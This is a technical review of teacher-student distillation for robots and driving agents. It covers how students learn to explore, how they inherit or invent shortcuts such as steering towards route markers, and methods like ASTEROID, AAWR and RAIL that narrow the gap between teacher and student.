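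Learning from reward as well as from the teacher can give a student a reason to look, because the student discovers that pressing the button increases its reward. *TGRL* makes this argument for combining imitation with reinforcement learning. Walsman and colleagues propose ELF Distillation, short for Explorer Learning from Follower, which trains two policies. The follower imitates the teacher, and the explorer seeks reward, guided by the follower's estimate of future reward. In Tiger Door, a follower that can use what the button reveals should expect a reward of about 10 after a press and 0 before it, which would encourage the explorer to press the button. The method did better than several alternatives in grid worlds and in tasks built on a first-person video game.

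### A teacher that adapts to its student

Engineers can also change the teacher. Messikommer and colleagues train teacher and student together, and the teacher maximises its task reward minus a penalty for disagreeing with the student:

E[r − λ KL(π_T‖π_S)].

Here r is the reward, π_T and π_S are the teacher's and student's policies, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty lowers the teacher's reward in situations where the student cannot predict the teacher's action, so the teacher learns to avoid those situations, even when they are several steps ahead. A second term in the training update directly adjusts the teacher's network to bring its actions closer to the student's in the situations it visits.

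Calculating the student's action at every step would require a camera image at every step, and a main reason to use a privileged teacher is to avoid producing so many images. Messikommer and colleagues therefore train a third network, the proxy student, to predict the student's action from the teacher's inputs. They produce images for only a sample of steps, and use those steps to train the student to match the teacher and the proxy to match the student. All three networks share their final layers, which are trained only on the teacher's reward.

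Only the teacher can identify the lava in the maze, so the student cannot predict the teacher's turns there. Outside the maze, the two have the same information. With the penalty, the teacher walked around the maze, and its student followed it to the target in every test run. The teacher chose a route on which the student did not need to know where the lava was, rather than gathering that information for the student.

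Flying a drone between obstacles does require the student to look. The simulated drone has to follow a velocity command while avoiding four pillars. The teacher receives the distance to each pillar whichever way the drone faces, so it can fly past pillars outside the camera's view. When trained with the penalty, the teacher turned the drone to face its direction of travel. Facing forward reduces the penalty because the student can predict the teacher's manoeuvres better when the pillars are in view, so the task reward did not need a term for the camera.

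In the third task, a robot arm opens a drawer and can block a nearby camera's view of the handle. One teacher trained with the penalty learned to grasp the handle from above, and another lowered part of the arm out of the way. In both cases the handle was visible just before the gripper touched it.

| Policy | Drone avoids pillars | Arm opens drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | over 98% | 100% |
| Student, behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
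| Student, DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Student, shared layers but teacher ignores student | 38% | 61% |
| Student, teacher adapts to student | 46% | 88% |

These are the figures in the paper's results tables; its text gives different ones for the drawer.

In the drone task, sharing the final layers without changing the teacher's goals (fourth row) accounts for 30 of the 38 points gained over DAgger. Adapting the teacher added the other eight, only slightly more than the standard error of about seven points over three training runs, so the success rates are weak evidence that the drone's turning helped. The evidence is stronger in the drawer task, where adapting the teacher added 27 points, about three times the standard error over five runs.

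Messikommer and colleagues also tested the two parts of the adaptation separately on the drawer task. Pulling the teacher's actions towards the student's, without the reward penalty, gave 74% success. The penalty alone gave 47%, with very large differences between runs. With both, success ranged from 77% to 95% across four penalty weights and was highest with the smallest weight.

Like the imitation loss, the penalty does not depend on how much reward is lost through each disagreement. In Tiger Door with λ = 1, a teacher that opens the right door immediately scores 10 − ln 2, or 9.31, because its student has to guess between two doors. A teacher that presses the button first scores 9 if its student has learned to do the same. The first teacher scores higher even though its student earns 0 and the second teacher's student earns 9. Pressing the button scores higher only if λ is above 1.44,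 so engineers may have to adjust λ to the amount of reward lost by looking.

### Hiding the answer from the teacher

A teacher that isn't given the answer has to search for it, and its student can copy the search. *Racing the Clock* (2026) applies this to a camera-driven agent that must find objects before a countdown ends. One of its teachers is given every target's location from the start. Another uses a room's contents only after exploration has revealed them, so its actions depend only on information that the student could find by exploring or learn from typical training scenes. The two teachers differ in other ways, so comparing their students would not isolate the effect of hiding the answer.

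Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) do something similar with human demonstrators in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*. They hide part of the task information from the demonstrator, and report that policies cloned from these "blindfolded" experts generalise better in robot manipulation and video games.

The drawback is that the teacher itself now has to solve the search problem. This may be easy for a program that plans routes through rooms, but for a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, it brings back much of the difficulty that privileged information was supposed to remove.

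### Learning to search from failed attempts

The best evidence that a teacher with access to the answer can teach a student to search comes from ASTEROID (Asymmetric Student Teacher Roll-Out In-context Distillation), a method by Poddar and colleagues. The teacher always has the answer and never explores. The student makes its own attempts, then learns to predict what the teacher would do from the record of those attempts.

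In the three-door example, where the correct door stays the same over repeated attempts, training goes in rounds:

1. The student first learns from the teacher's runs alone. It has no record of earlier attempts, so it opens a random door every time and is right one time in three.
2. This student then makes one attempt, and the researchers pair the result with a teacher run for the same correct door. If the student failed at door A, the teacher goes to B in half of such cases and to C in the other half. The student learns to choose between B and C after failing at A, and to return to a door that worked.
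3. The improved student makes two attempts. If it failed at A and B, the teacher always goes to C, so the student learns to go there too.

The finished student starts with an empty record and finds the door in two attempts on average. The student from the first round needs three on average, and about 30% of the time it still hasn't found the door after three attempts.

This is consistent with the argument about Tiger Door. The teacher never presses the button, but it does open door B whenever B is correct. The student's training data therefore contain every action it needs for the search, and it can infer from its own failures which actions are still worth trying.

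### The link to posterior sampling

ASTEROID's student learns a strategy close to posterior sampling, an established method for acting under uncertainty. An agent using this method keeps a probability for each possible answer, based on the evidence so far. It draws one answer at random according to those probabilities, acts for a whole attempt as if that answer were true, and then updates the probabilities.

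Poddar and colleagues show that the teacher's labels already follow this pattern. Let z be the hidden fact, h the student's record of past attempts and o its current observation. Among training examples that share h and o, the teacher's action a occurs with probability

P(a|h,o) = Σ p(z|h,o) π*(a|o,z),

where π* is the teacher's policy. The right-hand side describes drawing an answer z from the current probabilities and then acting as the teacher would if z were true. A student that fits the labels therefore learns posterior sampling without ever calculating the probabilities explicitly.

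The result holds only if whoever produced the record had no access to z. If the teacher had produced it, the teacher's first move would reveal the answer, as in the lighthouse recordings.

DAgger also trains on the student's own runs, but it performed worse than behaviour cloning in these tasks. Suppose each door is ten steps away. DAgger labels every step of the student's walk with the direction of the correct door. The same walk can therefore be labelled with the direction of A, B or C, depending on which door was correct. The student learns to choose a new direction at each step, so it wanders like the lighthouse imitator. ASTEROID trains the student to copy complete runs by the teacher and uses the student's own attempts only as context. In the teacher's runs, a step towards B is always followed by another step towards B, so the student learns to finish testing one guess before trying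 another.

An earlier theoretical paper, *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, considers tasks in which the student's history gradually reveals the hidden fact. It proves that imitation on the student's own runs suits such tasks better than learning from recordings.

### Eleven environments and a real robot

Poddar and colleagues tested the method in eleven environments. They report about twice the reward of the alternatives for the same number of attempts. The main groups of tasks were:

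| Task | What the student had to find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching grids of up to 25 × 25 cells | Position of the goal | Nearly matched the teacher once it had found the goal |
| Key and door | Positions of both | Remembered the door's position while searching for the key |
| Steering a point or a four-legged robot | Position of the goal | High success with the four-legged robot, where two alternatives stayed near zero |
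| Mazes seen through a 3 × 3 window | Layout and goal | More successes than behaviour cloning, in half the time |
| Finding an object in a simulated home | Which of several places held it | Approached a student trained on a planned search of every place |
| Inserting a peg using a wrist camera | Positions of peg and hole | About 78% success |
| Picking up a cube from touch and past actions alone | Positions of cube and arm | About 92% success, compared with 48% for behaviour cloning |

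On the robot manipulation tasks, ASTEROID needed roughly a hundredth as many simulation steps as reinforcement learning. A policy trained by reinforcement learning from the wrist camera reached about 10% success on the peg task after four days, while the privileged teacher exceeded 90% after about eight hours of training. In a 5 × 5 grid, however, reinforcement learning also produced a policy that searched well. Its disadvantage grew with the length and complexity of the task.

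Poddar and colleagues also had a general-purpose AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, write programs to control the arm in the peg task. It succeeded about 50% of the time with the wrist camera, and they conclude that such models lack the ability to explore. Their figures make this doubtful. The model succeeded only about 65% of the time with full information, so hiding the positions lowered its success rate by about 15 points, close to the gap of about 12 points between ASTEROID's student and its fully informed teacher. Most of the difference between the two systems may therefore come from skill at handling the peg.

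For the real robot test, the researchers placed a cube at random in a 10 cm by 2 cm strip. The arm had no camera or touch sensor, only its joint angles and the position of its gripper jaws. If the jaws closed completely, the cube was not there, and the student tried elsewhere. A behaviour-cloned student did not recover from a missed grasp. Poddar and colleagues report a 40% increase in success, but each policy had only ten trials. If the figure means percentage points, the difference is four trials, too few to rule out chance.

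The student also learned where goals tend to be. In one navigation task, all the training goals lay 0.7 units from the start. The student earned 99% of the maximum reward at that distance and 98% at 0.75, but only 41% at 1.0.

### When guessing is not enough

The proof that ASTEROID learns posterior sampling assumes that the training data cover the histories the student will produce, and that the network can represent posterior sampling and learns it exactly. Poddar and colleagues then relax the requirement for exact learning. If the student's average error per attempt is ε, its total reward over K attempts is at most εK below that of posterior sampling. For a student trained on a fixed set of recorded histories, the bound is εK(K + 1)/2. With a 1% error and 40 attempts, these bounds are 0.4 and 8.2 fewer successful attempts.

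They also assume that a wrong guess affects only the attempt in which it occurs. This assumption fails if the robot breaks the object or falls down a staircase. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the student may explore unsafely and suggest explicit safety constraints. The proof also covers only repeated attempts in which the hidden fact stays the same. In mazes and peg insertion, the student has a single run and its situation keeps changing, so the evidence there is experimental.

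Even perfect posterior sampling never takes some useful actions. In Tiger Door, it draws either "the treasure is on the left" or "the treasure is on the right" and opens that door. Pressing the button would be a waste under either assumption, so it never presses it. If the treasure stays in place over many rounds, guessing loses an average of 9 points in the first round and nothing afterwards. If the first mistake ends the task, the student cannot recover.

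The number of extra attempts can also grow with the number of possible answers. Suppose there are 100 doors and a sign to one side names the correct one. Posterior sampling needs 50.5 attempts on average, while a policy that reads the sign needs one. Poddar and colleagues state the general limit that a student cannot reduce its uncertainty if it can obtain the information only through actions outside the teacher's range.

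In the peg task, the student learned to sweep the camera across the table, although its teacher had no reason to. This is probably because the camera is attached to the wrist, so the student gets new views whenever it moves its hand to test a guessed position. If the camera were on a separate neck that the teacher never turned, the student would probably not learn to turn it either.

### Using privileged information to score actions

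Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, have no privileged teacher at all. They give the extra information to a value function, a network that predicts future reward and so helps to score the robot's actions. Their method, asymmetric advantage weighted regression (AAWR), uses the score

A(s,z,a) = Q(s,z,a) − V(s,z).

Let s be the true state and z the robot's memory of what it has observed. Q is the reward expected after action a, V is the reward expected if the robot acts as it usually does, and A = Q − V. The policy receives only z, and training maximises the average of exp(A/β) ln π(a|z). This is behaviour cloning with larger weights on actions with higher A, and β controls how much the weights differ.

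Weighting the teacher's labels could not help in Tiger Door because none of them was "press". In AAWR, the actions come from human demonstrations and the robot's own trials, which can include looking. The value function has access to the treasure's location, but it predicts the reward the robot will receive given what the robot remembers. It can therefore give a high score to an action that provides the robot with information the value function already has.

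β matters because exponential weights favour lucky guesses. Suppose a robot in Tiger Door starts by choosing the button and each door equally often, and always opens the correct door after a press. With β = 2, one round of weighting raises the probability of pressing from 33% to 38%. With β = 1, the same round lowers it from 33% to 27%, because the large weight on a correct guess more than offsets the small weight on a wrong one.

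Hu and colleagues compared AAWR with distillation on a simulated arm that has to find and pick up an object using a wrist camera. The distilled student improved quickly but levelled off at 80%. Its teacher always went straight to the object, and the student had learned to head for the centre of the workspace, which failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view. AAWR learned to scan the workspace and reached 100%.

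A real robot arm had to pick up an object using only its joint positions and an initial estimate of the object's location. AAWR succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 55% for the same algorithm without privileged information in the value function and 41% for behaviour cloning. Before the robot practised for 1,200 steps, AAWR succeeded in 71% of trials.

In four further tests, a real arm searched shelves and cabinets for a toy with its wrist camera, then handed over to π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, to grasp it. AAWR scored between 73 and 92 out of 100 for search quality, compared with 33 to 80 without the privileged information and 28 to 48 for behaviour cloning. A hand-written program that checked every hiding place scored higher in two of the four tests, but took about three to seven times as many steps. After AAWR's search, π₀ picked up the toy in only 40% to 50% of trials.

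In these four tests, AAWR learned entirely from human demonstrations, so people had already shown it how to search, and the privileged scores helped select the better examples. The evidence that a robot can improve its own looking comes mainly from the simulated task, where it practiced for 900,000 steps.

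## Does the student inherit the teacher's shortcut or find its own?

A student can fail because it lacks information, as when it brakes too late for a hidden pedestrian, but it can also fail with all the information it needs if it relies on the wrong cue. In robotics, most documented cases of this second failure are shortcuts that the student found itself. Several papers describe policies that exploit simulator errors, but a limited search found no report of a student learning such an exploit from its teacher and repeating it on a real robot. Experiments on image classifiers show that a student can either inherit a shortcut or find its own, depending largely on how the cue varies in the distillation data.

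### Teachers that exploit their simulators

Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns reward in the simulator, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (2024) copies a real scene into a simulator, trains a policy there on the exact state, and distils it into a student with a depth camera. In one test, a state-based policy trained without human demonstrations learned to open a toaster by pushing on the bottom, which worked because a simulated joint was slightly out of place. The researchers judged this unsafe and unlikely to work on a real toaster. Their full method adds demonstrations to the teacher's training, partly to discourage such behaviour, so no student learned to open the toaster this way.

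Other examples involve no teacher or student. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) trains a controller for a robotic fish using a simple model of water, in which a large slow stroke is indistinguishable from a small fast flutter. Without limits on its commands, the policy learned the flutter, which the real motor cannot reproduce. The researchers never ran that policy on the fish.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines neural-network simulators trained on 10,000 rows of recorded walking that contain no falls. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes of physics-based tests. The policies had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a working policy, where the simulators' prediction errors favoured them.

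A student would probably copy an exploit like the toaster trick, because its camera shows the toaster and the distillation loss measures only agreement with the teacher. The lack of reports may therefore be due more to what researchers publish and measure than to students not inheriting exploits. Engineers who notice an exploit correct the teacher before distilling it. Those who miss it see the student fail on the robot and may blame inaccurate simulation in general. Abuelsamen identifies one such gap in measurement in research on robot hands. Papers measure how far simulated fingers sink into an object in the reference poses prepared before training, but never in the motions the trained policy produces.

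*Reconciling Reality through Simulation* also reports the nearest thing to an inherited exploit. Students distilled only in simulation brought the real gripper very close to a plate or book before grasping it, and occasionally knocked it over. Students also trained with 15 real demonstrations left more space. The teacher may have learned that a close approach carries no penalty in simulation. But the paper does not compare the student's approach with the teacher's, and differences between real and simulated depth images could also have caused the problem.

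The closest candidate for a shortcut inherited from a flawed reward is the excessive stirring by Bai and colleagues' robot hand. The stirring may have come from the teacher's reward, but it has other possible explanations.

### Flaws that do not reach the student

A student cannot inherit a rule that depends on an input it lacks, and this sometimes helps it. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) trains robots to carry an object together. The teacher receives a label for the current stage of the task, and the permitted sequence of stages does not lead from the late stages back to the start. The teacher therefore cannot start again if something knocks the object far from its target late in the task. The student has no stage label and must infer the stage from its observations. An object far from its target looks like the beginning of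 the task, so the student restarts.

Policy averaging helps here because most situations in the training data that look like this one are the beginning of the task, so the teacher's average action is to go and pick up the object.

Engineers can also deliberately withhold a cue from the student. *VE2VF* (2026) trains a robot arm to insert plugs, using a teacher with a camera and a student that has only the arm's position, velocity and contact forces. Policies with cameras relied on visual details of the training scene and failed on new tasks. The student could not inherit that dependence because it had no camera. When the plug slipped off the surface of a USB socket, the student recovered, unlike policies trained by the other methods. The researchers attribute this to the teacher's visually guided corrections.

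### Planting a cue in the training data

Researchers can test where a shortcut comes from by adding an artificial cue to the training data of the teacher, the student or both. The clearest tests use image classifiers, which take no actions and have no privileged information, so these tests isolate the effect of copying the teacher.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) took teachers trained on ImageNet and distilled their ability to tell five species of wading bird apart into smaller students. They pasted a handwritten digit into one corner of the distillation images, with a different digit for each species. In the test images the digits were random, so a student that relied on the digit would be right about 20% of the time.

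| Teacher and student networks | Teacher, digits in all test images | Student, no digits | Student, digits in half the images | Student, digits in all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | 97.2% | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% |
| WideResNet101, MobileNet | 98.4% | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormer | 99.6% | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% |

These students learned by matching the teacher's output probabilities. The teachers' accuracy shows that the teachers ignored the digits, so the students found the shortcut themselves. They learned it from an accurate teacher because, in the distillation data, the teacher's answers were just as easy to predict from the digit as from the bird. This happened even though Chormai and colleagues used images with random digits to help choose the training settings, which an engineer unaware of the cue would not know to do.

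In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues varied the cues in both the teacher's and the student's training images. The three cues, which all indicated the same answer, were an ordinary photograph, a picture of an item of clothing, and a box of random pixels whose position depended on the class. Each training set contained one, two or all three cues, which gives seven possible sets for each network and 49 teacher-student combinations.

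When the box was informative in both sets, students learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and largely ignored the photograph. They may have inherited this shortcut from the teacher or found it in their own training data. Students also learned the clothing cue when their teacher had never encountered it, as long as it correlated with the box in the distillation data. The teacher used the box to produce correct labels, so the clothing predicted the labels the student learned from.

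In a second experiment, the input was a string of ones and zeros. The correct answer depended on whether a selected group of digits contained an odd or even number of ones, which is a hard rule to learn. A simpler group sometimes gave the same answer. The teacher had learned only the hard rule, and its students learned it too, except when the two groups gave the same answer in every distillation example. The more often the groups agreed, the longer the students took to learn the hard rule. Wu and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other kinds of data.

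### Evidence that students do inherit

Better evidence of inheritance comes from comparing a distilled student with one trained on the same images without the teacher. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li et al., 2022) makes this comparison with networks that classify gender from photographs of faces. The student's training images were chosen so that a student trained alone was about equally accurate for all racial groups. The teacher, trained on different images, was more accurate overall but relatively poor on one group. Distillation on the student's images improved the student's overall accuracy, but it improved less on that group and so became less fair. The uneven performance must have come from the teacher's outputs, since the images alone did not produce it.

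They found the same with harmless traits. A teacher trained to ignore changes in colour gave the same answer to an image and its recoloured version 92.5% of the time. A student distilled from this teacher did so 82.1% of the time, although it never trained on recoloured images, compared with 71.3% for a student trained alone. Students distilled from a teacher without the trait scored considerably lower than 82.1%.

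Inheritance was weaker for adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a particular network. Images that fooled the teacher also fooled a student trained alone 44.2% of the time, and students distilled in various ways 48% to 52% of the time. When the teacher was a transformer and the student was a convolutional network, which is a quite different design, distillation made little difference to how often these images fooled the student.

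Ojha and colleagues explain inheritance with a simple linear model. Suppose the teacher's output is z = w·x + b, where x contains m numbers. If the student matches z on m + 1 sufficiently different examples, its w and b must equal the teacher's. The student therefore copies the weight the teacher gives to every feature, including incidental features. A student that receives only the correct class for each example can fit the data with many different values of w and b.

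The same algebra shows when a student can find its own shortcut. Let x₁ describe the bird and x₂ the digit, and suppose the teacher uses only the bird, so z = x₁. If the digit always matches the bird in the distillation data, then x₂ = x₁, and a student with output ax₁ + cx₂ matches the teacher perfectly whenever a + c = 1. One solution is a = 0 and c = 1, which ignores the bird. If the bird and digit vary independently, the only solution is a = 1 and c = 0. But if the teacher uses only the digit, the only solution under independent variation is a = 0 and c = 1, so the student inherits the shortcut.

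Varied data can therefore prevent a student from finding its own shortcut while making it more likely to inherit the teacher's. The distinction is less clear in practice. When half of Chormai and colleagues' images had no digit, the data contained enough information to rule out the digit, but the students still lost 7 to 27 points.

Raza, Tariq and Son (2026) suggest in *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* that students may also rediscover cues their teachers used early in training and later dropped. They push the student's internal features away from those of a copy of the teacher saved 15% of the way through its training. This raised accuracy in most of their tests, but they did not plant a cue, so this is only indirect evidence that students rediscover shortcuts.

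### Steering towards the next route marker

The best-studied shortcut in robot students involves navigation in CARLA. Many driving students receive route markers, which are points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average, meant to show which way to go at junctions. In the recordings, the teacher's car always passes through these markers, so a student can also predict much of the steering by aiming at the next one.

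Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, discovered this while investigating why the best students of the time completed most of their routes, even though they had learned by behaviour cloning, without practice at correcting their own mistakes. The researchers trained the same network twice, once with markers and once with plain commands such as "turn right". The version with markers completed 84% of the average route and never strayed far from it, while the version with commands completed 56% and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras, a common way to teach recovery, did not raise route completion for the version with commands.

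When cars were then forced out of their lanes, the planned path bent towards the nearest marker, even in positions unlike anything in training. The student could therefore use each marker to correct accumulated steering errors and return to the centre of the lane.

The same rule is dangerous when the marker is beyond a bend. If the road runs straight for 20 metres and then turns left for another 20, a direct line to the marker at the end passes about 14 metres inside the corner. In tests at night, two students planned paths tilted towards such markers and drove into the opposing lane. One of them also produced a fairly accurate map of the road from its sensors, so the network contained the information needed to follow the bend, but that information had little influence on the planned path.

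Jaeger and colleagues traced part of the problem to a step that averaged the network's features over the whole scene, which discarded where things were. Replacing this step with a transformer decoder, which can attend to particular places, raised route completion from 84% to 93% and roughly halved collisions with fixed objects. Adding shifted and rotated images reduced those collisions further, to about a tenth of the original rate.

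### How LEAD weakened the marker's influence

Nguyen and colleagues trained the improved student network on recordings from the LEAD teacher, whose driving they had adapted to the student's sensors, but the student still followed markers too closely. If the marker was far away or in an unusual position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path broke down. If the marker was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the student steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic. Both problems occurred in clear weather on open roads with little traffic, so poor visibility and poor demonstrations were unlikely causes.

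They identified two causes. A single marker does not specify a multi-step manoeuvre such as a lane change, so driving straight at the marker is a convenient substitute. The marker also entered the network very late, after six decoder layers had combined the planned path with information about the scene. A small recurrent layer then used the marker's coordinates to adjust the path one point at a time, which left little opportunity to weigh the marker against obstacles. The marker influenced only steering, while another part of the network chose the speed without it.

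Nguyen and colleagues first removed the recurrent layer and supplied the marker earlier, alongside the information about the scene. They then gave the student the previous, current and next markers, and let the car get closer to each marker before switching to the next.

| Student trained on LEAD's recordings | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| One marker, late recurrent layer | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
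| One marker, recurrent layer removed | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| Three markers, recurrent layer removed | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

If the ranges are standard deviations over three training runs, the first change clearly helped on both benchmarks. The second helped on Bench2Drive, but its 1.4-point gain on Longest6 v2 is within the normal variation between runs. The first change both removed the layer and supplied the marker earlier, and the second both added markers and switched between them later, so the scores can't be used to separate the effects within each pair.

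Most types of infraction became less frequent, but the car left its route more often because it no longer turned sharply back towards the marker after going off course. The shortcut had been making up for the lack of a skill that behaviour cloning does not teach well.

The teacher plans along a detailed route and doesn't need to aim at sparse markers, so the student did not inherit the rule of aiming at them. But the student never receives the detailed route, which encouraged it to adopt the rule.

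### Causal confusion and copying the last action

A student can also mistake an effect of the teacher's decisions for their cause, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues demonstrated this causal confusion in video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen, which made imitators play worse.

A student may learn to repeat the previous action because it usually predicts the next one. Suppose a recorded car switches between driving and waiting once every 100 frames. A student that always repeats the last action matches the recording in 99 frames out of 100, so it scores better than one that reads the traffic light correctly 97% of the time. On the road, however, the last action is the student's own, so once this student stops, it never starts again.

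In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied students that receive several past images. Such a student can infer its previous action from the apparent motion, even if no image shows that action directly. As a remedy, the researchers trained the student to discard information about the action. Memory can help a student by revealing friction or another car's speed, but it can also hurt by revealing what the student was just doing.

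### What a planner with perfect perception gets wrong

When a camera-driven student fails, it is hard to tell whether it misread the scene or used the wrong rule. *PlanT 2.0* avoids this problem by giving the student the exact position, size and speed of surrounding objects, along with a map of the road. The student learned by behaviour cloning from about 500,000 samples of PDM-Lite's driving. It scored 74.7 on Longest6 v2, slightly above PDM-Lite's 73. The researchers then edited individual scenes and recorded how the student's plan changed.

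In one scene, a construction site blocked the car's lane. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane or the side of the road, the student still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the site in place but deleted the traffic cones behind the warning sign, the student planned a path straight into the site. The student had learned to respond to the cones with a fixed manoeuvre, a rule that works in nearly every training scene because CARLA has so few kinds of obstacle.

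The student also largely memorised the manoeuvre itself. PDM-Lite changes lanes in almost the same way every time, so the recordings contain little variation. When the researchers moved the car closer to the obstacle, the student did not steer more sharply, and its planned path hit the obstacle. PDM-Lite also passes very close to obstacles. That is safe for a program with exact control of its path, but small errors in the student's plan made the car scrape the obstacles.

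*PlanT 2.0* attributes another failure to the teacher's rigid behaviour. PDM-Lite begins to pull out only when the road is clear, and the recordings include only successful drives. In the training data, a car turned towards the other lane therefore always has a clear road ahead. The student learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it was safe to go. In four scenes where oncoming traffic blocked the way, the researchers rotated the car on the spot. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming cars were still in the student's input. Training with slightly rotated cars reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The student developed this rule itself, since PDM-Lite keeps checking for predicted collisions throughout the manoeuvre.

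A scene with a parked car shows how two types of failure can combine. The student predicts where the car it drives will be over the next two seconds. If a parked car is about to pull out, the recorded positions already include the braking that follows, so the label contains information about the future and teaches the student to brake before it observes a reason to. The student then found its own cue in the arrangement of parked cars, which is unique to this scenario and reveals what will happen.

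Braking early made matters worse because CARLA times the parked car's movement using the student's speed, so slowing down delayed it. The student ended up closer to the parked car than in any training example. At distances below six metres, the student planned to drive at 36 kilometres per hour, and it hit the parked car when that car pulled out.

The student had perfect perception, but its input left out some relevant facts. It repeatedly hit fences when oncoming cars forced it to the edge of the road, because its input doesn't include fences, which the teacher, PDM-Lite, takes into account. The student also isn't given its own speed and seems to estimate it from the speed limit. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 120 kilometres per hour while a pedestrian was crossing ahead, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. In preliminary experiments, giving the student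 its actual speed made overall driving worse, which *PlanT 2.0* attributes to causal confusion.

### Tests that tell the cases apart

Wu and colleagues define precisely what it means for a model to rely on particular facts. Let z be all the facts that generate a scene g(z), such as the position of each cone and the colour of the traffic light, and let z_I be some of them. A model f relies only on z_I in that scene if

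f(g(z′)) = f(g(z))

for every altered scene z′ in which those facts stay the same. A planner that relies only on which parts of the road are blocked would keep its path when the cones disappear but the obstacle remains. *PlanT 2.0*'s student fails this test.

Changing the cue shows that the student uses it, but not where the student learned to. For that, researchers have to make the same change for the teacher. Chormai and colleagues divided each image into a grid of 16 patches and measured how much each patch affected the output of both networks. They replaced the digit with a different one and covered the other patches one at a time. The score for a patch p was

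R_p = f(x) − f(x without p).

The teacher's decisions depended on the bird, while students trained to match only its outputs depended mainly on the digit. Patch scores still correlated positively with the teacher's only for students trained with SubDistill, which also matches the parts of the teacher's internal features most relevant to the task. With digits in every distillation image, these students scored between 58% and 86%.

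If teacher and student both respond to the cue, inheritance is likely but not certain. A third network, trained on the same data without the teacher, can help test this, as in Ojha and colleagues' experiment with faces. If this network responds to the cue just as strongly, the data alone may explain the shortcut.

*One Phase Is Enough* makes a similar comparison for robots, training the same network either by distillation with DAgger or by reinforcement learning from images, with equal computing time. The two policies did about equally well in the training conditions. When objects were heavier, goals were farther away or the camera view shifted, the distilled student lost about 42% of its success rate, while the policy trained by reinforcement learning lost 14%. Something about distillation made the student less robust, but the experiment did not isolate a cue responsible for the difference.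 The student may have learned shortcuts, or reinforcement learning may have exposed the other policy to a wider range of situations.

To check for unsupported behaviour, researchers can give the student the missing information and retrain it. If the failure disappears, the lack of that information probably caused it. If the failure remains, the result is harder to interpret, because a new input can also introduce a new shortcut, as the speed input did in *PlanT 2.0*. Varying only the added input after retraining helps show whether the student uses it sensibly.

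The traffic-cone case still lacks the comparison with the teacher, PDM-Lite. PDM-Lite has some rules written for particular scenarios, so it might also react badly to a construction site in an unusual place. Since it runs in the same simulator, researchers could test it in the edited scenes. If it also swerved for a site in the opposite lane, the student would have inherited at least part of the teacher's mistake.

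## What closes the gap between teacher and student?

In simulated tests, engineers have closed most of the gap either by keeping the teacher from using information the student lacks or by letting the student learn from reward as well as from the teacher. Both methods bring back some of the work that privileged distillation avoids. A third method keeps the trained teacher as the robot's controller and estimates its missing inputs from sensor data, which works only when the data contains enough information.

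### Hiding private information from the teacher

The designers of LEAD decided by hand which information their driving teacher could use. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, automate that decision. They train two encoders, networks that compress an observation into a list of numbers. One encodes the teacher's observations and the other encodes the student's. A single policy can act on the output of either encoder. It learns from the teacher's encoder, and the deployed robot runs it on the student's. Each round of training has three steps:

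1. The policy acts on the teacher's encoded observations, and the researchers record what the student would have observed at each moment.
2. With the policy fixed, they train the encoders to give matching outputs for the same moment and different outputs for different moments.
3. With the encoders fixed, they improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the ordinary task reward.

For a batch of moments, let t_i and s_i be the encoded teacher and student observations at moment i. The main loss in step 2 is

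−ln [exp(t_i·s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(t_i·s_j/τ)],

averaged with the same expression in the other direction. The fraction is the probability of matching the teacher's observation to the right student observation in the batch, and τ controls how strongly it favours the closest match. A fact the student cannot observe doesn't help with the matching, so the teacher's encoder has no reason to keep it. Two further terms pull matching outputs closer together and limit how much each encoder update changes the policy's actions.

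The encoders must stay fixed in step 3, because reinforcement learning would otherwise put private information back into the teacher's encoder, since that increases reward. Mammadov and colleagues tested this with a target hidden in one of four corners, whose location only the teacher receives. When reinforcement learning could change the encoders, the teacher always succeeded but the student succeeded only 28% of the time. With the encoders fixed, both always succeeded. A separate network trained to predict the target corner from the teacher's encoded observations was right 25.4% of the time, about as often as guessing.

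They compared several methods on this task and three others. In the obstacle grid, the student sees only the three cells ahead of it. In the box task, the student has to collect five boxes using a first-person camera, while the teacher receives the boxes' positions. In the running task, the student sees only the right half of each image. Each table cell gives the teacher's result and then the student's.

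| Method | Corner search | Obstacle grid | Collecting boxes | Running (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 100% / 38% | 100% / 15% | 100% / 84% | 2,187 / −484 |
| Messikommer and colleagues' adaptive teacher | 93% / 37% | 95% / 74% | 93% / 49% | 963 / 721 |
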